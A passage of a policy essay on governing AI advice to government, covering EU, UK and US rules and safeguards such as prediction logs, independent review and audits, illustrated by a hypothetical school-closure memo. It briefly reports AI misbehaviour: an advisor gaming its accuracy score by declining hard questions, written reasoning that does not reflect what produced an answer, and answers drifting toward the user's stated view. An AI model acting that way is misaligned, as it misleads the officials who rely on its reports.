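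President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 on "gold standard science" comes closer to the problem of false evidence. It applies to the scientific information that agencies use, whatever tool produced it. The science must be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review, among other conditions. Agencies must also disclose the models behind influential findings, and should generally not rely on highly unlikely, overly precautionary scenarios. Under that last rule, officials in the pandemic would have had to argue about whether a reasonable worst case was too pessimistic to use.

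The president signed the order the day after Kennedy's commission published its report. The report did not meet several of these conditions, but the order has a senior appointee in each agency handle alleged violations and gives outsiders no right to sue. The counties and charities that challenged the grant conditions relied instead on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

### The European list of high-risk uses

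Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, in areas including education, employment, access to public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The list covers AI systems that help judges research the facts and the law. It has no equivalent entry for systems that help ministers choose policies, although a minister's decision may affect far more people.

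The Act has this omission because it was designed mainly to protect individuals from decisions about them. The list includes a system that decides whether one family receives a benefit, but it would not include a chatbot that recommends cutting the benefit for everyone, unless the chatbot fell under another entry. The Birmingham case might also have fallen outside the list had it happened in the EU, because the policing entries mostly concern assessments of individual people, and Copilot had supplied a false claim about a club's supporters as a group.

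Even a listed use can be exempt from the strictest duties if it does not materially influence the decision, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Much of what advisers do is preparatory in the ordinary sense, including choosing which studies reach the minister, and that choice can determine the outcome. Regulators could read the exemption narrowly, since it applies only when the influence is not material.

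Where the duties apply, they reflect some of the evidence on deference. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, and a public body that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models cover matters such as documentation and, for the most capable models, serious risks, but they don't settle who is accountable for a particular piece of advice.

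### British guidance

The UK relies mostly on guidance. The Treasury first published the Aqua Book, its guide to analytical quality, in 2015, after errors in a government model contributed to the collapse of a rail franchise competition. The guide sets separate roles for the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and an assurer who confirms that suitable checks were done. It also requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their results.

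This division fits AI advice well because it depends on the purpose of the analysis, not the technology. An official who asks a chatbot a question and pastes the answer into a briefing has done analysis without an assurer, and has arguably acted as both commissioner and analyst. But the official may not think of this as analysis. Civil servants who build a model of hospital demand know that the Aqua Book applies to them, but few people would think of it while asking a chatbot about small businesses.

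The Government Digital Service's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, covers chatbots directly. Its ten principles include knowing AI's limitations, choosing the right tool for the job and keeping "meaningful human control" at the right stages. The principles are sensible but so general that a department could have claimed to follow them in almost any of the cases above until someone checked a reference.

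The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decision-making processes with public effect or deal directly with the public. Outsiders could learn from a published record that a department uses a briefing tool, what it is for and who is responsible for it, but not that the tool drafted a particular paper a minister read. Kyle's conversations became public through a request for those specific records. The standard does not replace such requests, because it covers tools rather than each use of them.

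### Do frameworks for narrow tools fail?

Relins and Birks argue that rules like these depend on accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability, four properties that developers could manage when each AI system did one job. A police force that bought face-recognition software could learn the software's error rate and compare it across ethnic groups. But a general-purpose model will attempt any task an official can describe, so the force can't test every use in advance.

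The AI Playbook deals with generative AI at length, and the EU has rules for general-purpose models, so the claim that the frameworks were written for narrow tools is out of date if taken literally. Relins and Birks acknowledge that some frameworks engage seriously with the move beyond narrow tools. They object that even these frameworks ultimately rely on expert review and human oversight, which they consider inadequate.

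Checking a written analysis often takes much less work than producing it. Discovering that six articles cited in South Africa's AI policy did not exist, for example, did not require rewriting the policy. A reviewer can also test only the two or three numbers on which a recommendation depends. Some writers nonetheless present human oversight as a dilemma, because a reviewer who already knows the right answer or can work it out independently did not need the system, and one who can't is unable to check it. The dilemma is real for errors that seldom come to light, such as an omitted study or a poor choice of options, where a proper check can take nearly as long as the original work.

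Their claims about accuracy and bias need similar limits. Forecasting contests measure the accuracy of general-purpose models on at least one kind of task. Relins and Birks themselves cite experiments that detected racial bias in language models through indirect tests, so such bias can be measured. But these measurements apply only to the version tested, and developers may change a model several times a year without users noticing.

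The argument is more convincing on explanations. Relins and Birks cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect what produced its answer. Courts can apply Judge Cooper's rule against reasons invented after a decision only if they can tell when an agency has supplied them. A chatbot can generate a detailed rationale for any policy in seconds, and if officials include it in the original document, a court may struggle to tell that nobody relied on it.

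The cases also support their criticism of rules that reserve strict checks for high-stakes uses. They point out that the stakes depend on how a text is later used. A routine incident summary, for example, becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is at risk. In South Africa, the officials said they had used ChatGPT for editing. In Birmingham, the police at first thought the source was an ordinary web search. Both uses would look clerical to anyone classifying them in advance, so tests such as "principal basis" or "significant influence" would probably not have led to a check on either.

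People could still be held to account. Deloitte had a contract, the British and South African officials had to face parliamentary committees, and the US health department had to defend its reasons in court. Those duties apply to a document or a decision, and it made little difference whether a person or a chatbot had introduced the error. They are less useful for preventing errors. The Commons committee learned about the use of Copilot only after the chief constable had denied using AI, and South Africa's minister learned about the use of ChatGPT only after embarrassing newspaper coverage had led his department to ask.

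Relins and Birks also warn that AI text blends in with colleagues' writing, which makes it hard to tell what the system contributed and what a person is responsible for. The new British guidance formally resolves this by making each official responsible for whatever they produce with AI. But the official who uses the tool is often junior, works to someone else's deadline and does not decide how much the department spends on checking. South Africa's MPs raised the same problem when they asked why only two people had been suspended for a draft that so many others had approved.

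## Safeguards for AI systems that advise on policy

If an AI advisor is right more often than the officials it advises, officials who overrule it will make worse decisions on average, which in an epidemic means more deaths. A safeguard against following bad advice may also make officials less likely to follow good advice.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls the strong form of this view AI preemptionism. It holds that a reliable system's answer should replace the user's reasons, because if the system has regularly outperformed the user, mixing the user's judgement back in risks making the result less accurate.

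Suppose an advisor gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, an official gets 75% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 30% of the questions, and the advisor will be right in three-quarters of those disagreements. An official who always defers gets 90% right, while one who keeps her own view in a random half of the disagreements gets 82.5%.

A trial with doctors produced a similar order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with or without a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who worked without AI scored 75%, those who consulted it after forming their own view scored 82%, and those who saw its opinion first scored 85%. The AI alone scored just under 90%. The differences between the three scores involving AI could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the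 doctors improved on the AI's own answers.

### Weighing all the evidence

Lange rejects preemptionism, the view that users should replace their own reasons with an expert system's judgment. A system's success may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know, and it gives no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong. A user who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained answer also has nothing left to check that answer against.

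On Lange's "total evidence" account, the system's answer is a weighty reason that the user combines with her others. She should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- she has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

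Otherwise she should defer. In practice this makes deference the default, and the result depends on whether officials can recognise the exceptions. Ministers can easily persuade themselves that they have information the advisor lacks. Suppose the official in the calculation has relevant private knowledge in a third of the disagreements and is right in 60% of those. If she overrules the advisor only in those cases, she is right 92% of the time, which is better than if she always deferred. If she wrongly believes she has such knowledge in every disagreement, her accuracy falls back to 75%.

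Lange concluded that few systems met the conditions for deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools came close. Since then, the best AI systems have built a substantial record in forecasting contests on short-term questions with clear answers. That record is little evidence of how well they would advise on whether to close schools in a new epidemic. If an advisor has answered only five comparable questions and got four right, the 95% interval for its true success rate is 28% to 99%. With 80 right out of 100, the interval would be 71% to 87%.

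Under Lange's conditions, the official should not defer automatically to an AI with so little track record, but the conditions don't specify whom to trust instead. Human experts have no track record on the new virus either, and the AI may still be the best-informed adviser available. The official has to treat its answer as an argument and check the premises. She should also keep a record, so that the next official has more evidence.

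### A memo on closing schools

In a hypothetical case, a new respiratory virus is spreading in early February, and a country's hospitals have 2,000 beds for patients with the virus. The health minister's office asks an AI advisor whether to close the schools. The advisor generates a memo recommending that all schools close for four weeks from 10 February. According to the memo, hospitals will "very likely" run out of beds if schools stay open, and closing the schools "should" prevent this.

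The recommendation may be right, but nobody could show that its predictions about hospital beds were wrong, because they include no dates or numerical probabilities. The office therefore asks the advisor to restate its main claims for a prediction log, a dated record that nobody can edit.

| Claim | Probability | When someone can score it |
|---|---|---|
| If schools stay open, patients will exceed 2,000 beds by 31 March | 80% | Only if schools stay open |
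| If schools close, patients will exceed 2,000 beds by 31 March | 30% | Only if schools close |
| Children brought the virus home in at least a quarter of early February's household outbreaks | 90% | After a survey due in mid-March |

One of the two claims about beds can never be scored, whatever the minister decides, but the claim about households can be scored in either case. That claim matters because closing schools does little if children rarely spread the virus. A log for policy advice needs to include claims about the premises behind the advice as well as the final result.

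Banks already compare their models' output with what happened, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "outcomes analysis". If the errors exceed a set threshold, the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the comparison also tests that judgement.

A log takes time to become informative. Suppose an advisor gives 20 events a 90% chance each, and an auditor judges the advisor overconfident if 15 or fewer happen. The auditor would wrongly flag a well-calibrated advisor about 4% of the time. If the events had a 75% chance, the auditor would detect the overconfidence only 59% of the time. A ministry that makes one decision about schools every few years will never collect 20 outcomes, so it has to rely partly on the advisor's record on related questions.

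Departments could also game the log by filling it with easy questions or wording claims so loosely that almost any outcome fits. To prevent this, an outside body could choose some of the questions and judge the outcomes.

Updates can also make a model's earlier test scores out of date. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a log of changes to each system. If an update significantly altered the results, the reasoning or the effects on different groups, the agency would have to give notice and explain the change. A ministry could detect such changes by rerunning a fixed set of questions after each update. It would need new questions to measure the updated model's accuracy, because the model may have learned the answers to the old ones in training.

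### Room to say "I don't know"

An AI system's confidence scores may not match how often it is correct. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) warned participants of this in *Who Goes First?*, an experiment with veterinary radiologists. Officials need the same warning until a log shows how often claims made with 80% confidence turn out to be true.

They can also tell the advisor to decline any part of a question for which it lacks evidence. In the example, the advisor then reports that it has no good evidence on how readily children spread the new virus. Its first memo had assumed that they spread it as readily as influenza. If they do, the risk of running out of beds after a closure is 30%. If they hardly spread it, the risk is 70%. The advisor has no basis for preferring either assumption, so it weights them equally and puts the risk at 50%. It also lowers its probability for the household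 claim from 90% to 50%. The expected benefit of closing schools falls from 50 percentage points to 30.

In the film-trivia experiments, people with access to AI rarely declined to answer, even when they knew almost nothing. An advisor that admits ignorance addresses this failure, but it can also game its accuracy score by declining hard questions. If it answers only the 40 easiest questions out of 100 and gets 38 right, its accuracy is 95%, but it gives no help with the other 60. Its accuracy should always be reported with the share of questions it declined.

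Officials can get around an AI advisor's abstention by asking other chatbots until one answers. Abstentions may also lead people to trust an advisor more than they should. In the personal-finance experiment, even random abstentions made confident people more willing to accept the advisor's other advice.

### Several models

The office puts the same question to two other AI systems. The first memo gave a 30% risk after a closure, and the other systems give 35% and 65%. Reporting only the average of 43% would hide why the estimates differ. The two lower estimates are not independent, because both rely on the same influenza study, while the highest assumes that children spread the virus much less. The minister should see all three numbers with that explanation.

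The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess their models together and check whether shared assumptions, data or methods could make several fail at once.

Seeing several AI answers may also pressure people to conform. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with advice from AI systems. The researchers separately measured how often participants switched to a correct AI answer and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. A department could test its staff in the same way before paying for more models. It would also have to log every answer as it arrived. Otherwise, an office could consult five systems and show the minister only the two answers that supported his view.

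### Writing down a view first

The official responsible for the advice records her own estimates before opening the memo. She puts the risk of running out of beds at 60% if schools stay open and 50% if they close. She expects so little benefit because a week-long school holiday begins on 17 February, so the schools will be shut for part of the period anyway. Nobody has told the AI about the holiday. When someone does, it lowers its estimate of the risk with schools open from 80% to 75%, which reduces the estimated benefit of closing them to 25 percentage points.

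Lange would let her question the advice based on independent evidence such as the holiday. She wrote it down beforehand, so nobody can suspect her of inventing it to avoid a conclusion she disliked.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this safeguard on 19 radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's opinion together with the image, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first took no longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, but those who saw its opinion at the start gained only slightly in accuracy, because they also followed its mistakes.

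So a prior view protects people from bad advice partly by making them stubborn. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study seem to have been more flexible. After they recorded a view, the AI showed them where it agreed and disagreed, and they had to keep or revise each answer. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Having to respond to each disagreement may have helped, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

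In the doctors' trial, the AI's answers also drifted towards the doctor's opinion, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering that opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested four language models on yes-or-no questions and found that human experts' answers influenced them more than other models' answers did. Officials should therefore keep their view out of the prompt and compare it with the AI's answer only afterwards.

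The safeguard matters most in an emergency, when officials are in a hurry and will be most tempted to skip it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and the AI's advice influenced them more when they were short of time.

A cautious official can make the record useless by writing that the decision "depends on the evidence". Requiring a probability and a reason makes this harder, and software can withhold the memo until she has submitted both. A stricter rule would make her explain why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this reduced overreliance. In that research, people also tended to find the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. Officials who resent the task can ask a chatbot to write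 the objections.

### A reviewer with standing to object

The official has already worked on the advice, so someone else has to challenge it. American bank regulators call this "effective challenge". Their current guidance, issued on 17 April 2026 to replace a 2011 version, describes it as critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing and influence to get changes made. A junior analyst who notices the assumption about influenza may lack the standing to delay a paper for the minister. The minister's political adviser could delay it but is not independent.

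The guidance supports this safeguard less strongly than its reputation suggests. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the new version drops the detailed treatment of separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge a model's developers. Those details gave reviewers independence and standing in practice.

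The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, announced that it and the other regulators would ask for information about banks' use of both.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that does cover them, calling them "Super Intelligence". The framework includes independent challenge and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that this framework creates no enforceable requirements either. A government that wants effective challenge for its own AI advice can use banking's definition, but it would have to write its own enforceable rule.

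The evidence for the practice comes mainly from supervisors' experience and from inquiries, and no experiment has tested the practice on advice to ministers. The Swedish and British inquiries both found that ministers relied too heavily on one official view, which is a good reason to assign someone else to question it.

In the example, the reviewer works for the national statistics office and reports neither to the minister nor to the team that runs the AI. He notices that the memo ignores nurses who would have to stay home with their children, which could leave beds without staff. Checking references would not have revealed this. He can't veto the recommendation, but his objection must reach the minister unedited. In response, the office adds emergency childcare for health workers to the plan.

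A department could undermine the review by choosing an agreeable reviewer or giving him only an hour to read the file. The reviewer could also undermine it by asking the AI that wrote the memo to review it. Ministers will soon ignore a reviewer who objects to everything. Logging each reviewer's objections and checking later which ones were justified would expose those who object too little or too much.

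### Audits of human review

Officials can sign a memo without reading it. Caputo proposes random audits to find officials who approve AI recommendations faster than they could possibly check them. A memo and appendices totaling 12,000 words take 48 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an official who approves them after six minutes has not properly reviewed them. Auditors would also look for officials who never overrule the system or seem to do so at random. For the most serious decisions, officials would have to give written reasons for accepting a recommendation.

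The rate at which reviewers override an AI advisor is hard to interpret. If 2% of the advisor's memos contain a serious error, even a reviewer who catches every such error has a 36% chance of finding none in 50 memos. A target for overrides would only encourage reviewers to reject trivial points. Reviewers can game a check on review time even more easily, by leaving the document open while they do something else.

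Auditors could learn more by planting errors in practice memos and seeing how many a reviewer finds. A reviewer who normally notices 90% of errors will find at least four of five planted ones about 92% of the time, compared with about 19% for a reviewer who normally notices half. The method tests only whether reviewers notice the kinds of error that auditors think of planting, which may not include a missing option or a badly chosen question. Auditors must also ensure that the practice memos never reach a minister.

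### Facts kept apart from value choices

The first memo's recommendation to close the schools combined a prediction with a judgement about what matters. Caputo warns of "value laundering", in which officials present a political choice as the neutral output of a machine and blame the machine if people object. He would require agencies to identify the value choices in an AI system's behaviour and explain how they made those choices.

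The factual part of the school memo is the estimate that closing schools would reduce the risk of running out of beds by 25 percentage points. The closure would cover 15 school days besides the holiday, so the country's million pupils would lose 15 million days of schooling in total. Dividing 15 million by 0.25 gives 60 million, so if these are the only effects that count, the minister should close the schools only if he would give up at least 60 million school days to prevent a certain shortage of beds. An AI can do the division, but the minister has to make that judgement and defend it.

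The separation between estimates and value judgments is never complete. Choosing to count beds and school days but not parents' lost wages was itself a value judgment. The office could also add or remove effects until the analysis supported the answer it wanted. The reviewer therefore needs to examine the list of effects as well as the estimates, and the minister needs to see what the office left out.

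### Records and a named official

Caputo's main proposal is a "Model and System Dossier", a file that an agency would have to compile for each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would describe the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and monitoring, and list the officials responsible for it. The file would be part of the official record of the agency's action, and the agency would have to preserve and disclose it like the rest of that record. Courts would generally presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if an independent auditor had confirmed that the agency met the standards, but challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw.

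A dossier describes a system, so a later inquiry into the school closure would also need a record of the particular exchange. The office keeps the question, every prompt and output, the model versions, the official's first estimates, the reviewer's objection and the minister's reasons. The office also keeps the discarded first memo because it shows that the advisor was initially much more confident.

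These records show what the AI produced but not necessarily why. Caputo suggests checking the AI's explanations against the evidence they cite and against the system's behaviour in similar cases. For example, an investigator could rerun the school question with the assumption that children hardly spread the virus. If the recommendation stayed the same, the reason given in the memo was probably not what produced it. If a company refuses to disclose how its system works, Caputo would let a court and the challengers' experts examine the details in confidence.

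Officials can evade the duty to keep records by testing questions on a private phone and entering only the most convenient version in the official system. Automatic logging can't prevent this, although an unusually polished first prompt might make an auditor suspicious.

Finally, one named official is accountable for the advice, and the minister for the decision. In the example, the accountable official is the one who wrote down her view, because she decided what went to the minister. She must have the authority to delay the memo and the budget to have it checked, or naming her only settles in advance who will be blamed.

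### Scoring the memo

The minister closes the schools on 10 February. The number of patients peaks at 1,700, and his office calls the closure a success. In mid-March the survey shows that children brought the virus home in only 8% of household outbreaks. The comparison below is drawn from the log and uses the Brier score, on which lower is better.

| Claim | First memo | Revised memo | Did it happen? | First memo's score | Revised memo's score |
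|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients exceed 2,000 beds with schools closed | 30% | 50% | No | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Children started at least a quarter of household outbreaks | 90% | 50% | No | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident first memo did better on the prediction about beds. But it recommended the closure because it wrongly assumed that children spread the virus readily. Something else, perhaps adults' own caution, probably kept most of the beds free. The revised memo has the better average score, 0.25 against 0.45 (lower is better). Two outcomes are far too few to judge an advisor, so they go into the log with the advisor's other predictions.

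Nobody will ever know whether the hospitals would have run out of beds if the schools had stayed open, but a parliamentary committee can still usefully question the official and the minister about the decision. The official can show that she found the weak assumption before the minister decided. The minister has to explain why a 25-point reduction in risk, which he knew was doubtful, was worth losing 15 million days of school.

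### Delay, caution and secrecy

If infections double every four days, delaying a decision by a day means 19% more infections when the measure starts, and delaying it by a week means more than three times as many. Recording a view first causes very little delay, but independent review takes much longer. In the doctors' trial, recording a view first added about a minute to a case that took ten and a half minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

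In its guidance to banks, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before anyone has finished validating it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limits, tell the people affected by those limits, and consider restricting the model's use. A minister could likewise close schools for one week while the reviewer works, after which the closure would end unless he renewed it.

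Procedural requirements also accumulate. Caputo describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles. It had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation ran to 200 pages. He argues that AI audits could be cheaper because an agency can reuse them across many decisions, but he concedes that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems. Nobody has yet run such a scheme long enough to learn whether costs rise this way.

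A permanent record of an AI's advice may unintentionally lead cautious officials to defer to the AI more than they did before records were kept. If a minister overrules a warning and people die, the file will show that he was warned, but if he follows bad advice, he can cite the file in his defence. To counter this, an inquiry would have to examine accepted advice as closely as rejected advice, and judge both by the reasons written down at the time.

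The safeguards can also keep good advice from being used, as may have happened with the radiologists. A ministry can reduce this risk by relaxing them where the log contains good evidence of the advisor's accuracy. For example, if an advisor has for several years predicted bed numbers two weeks ahead more accurately than the ministry's own staff, officials can use those forecasts by default and save the reviewer's time for questions like the school closure.

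Secrecy is sometimes justified, because prompts can contain patients' details or reveal security weaknesses. Publishing them could also show lobbyists which sources an advisor relies on, and therefore where to place misleading material. The office can reduce most of these risks by removing the sensitive passages before publication and giving the full file to an independent body on the day of the decision.

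Fixing the publication date in advance would prevent a delay like the one in publishing SAGE's minutes in 2020. If the office published the school memo on 10 February, an outside paediatrician could challenge the assumption about influenza while the minister still had time to reopen the schools.
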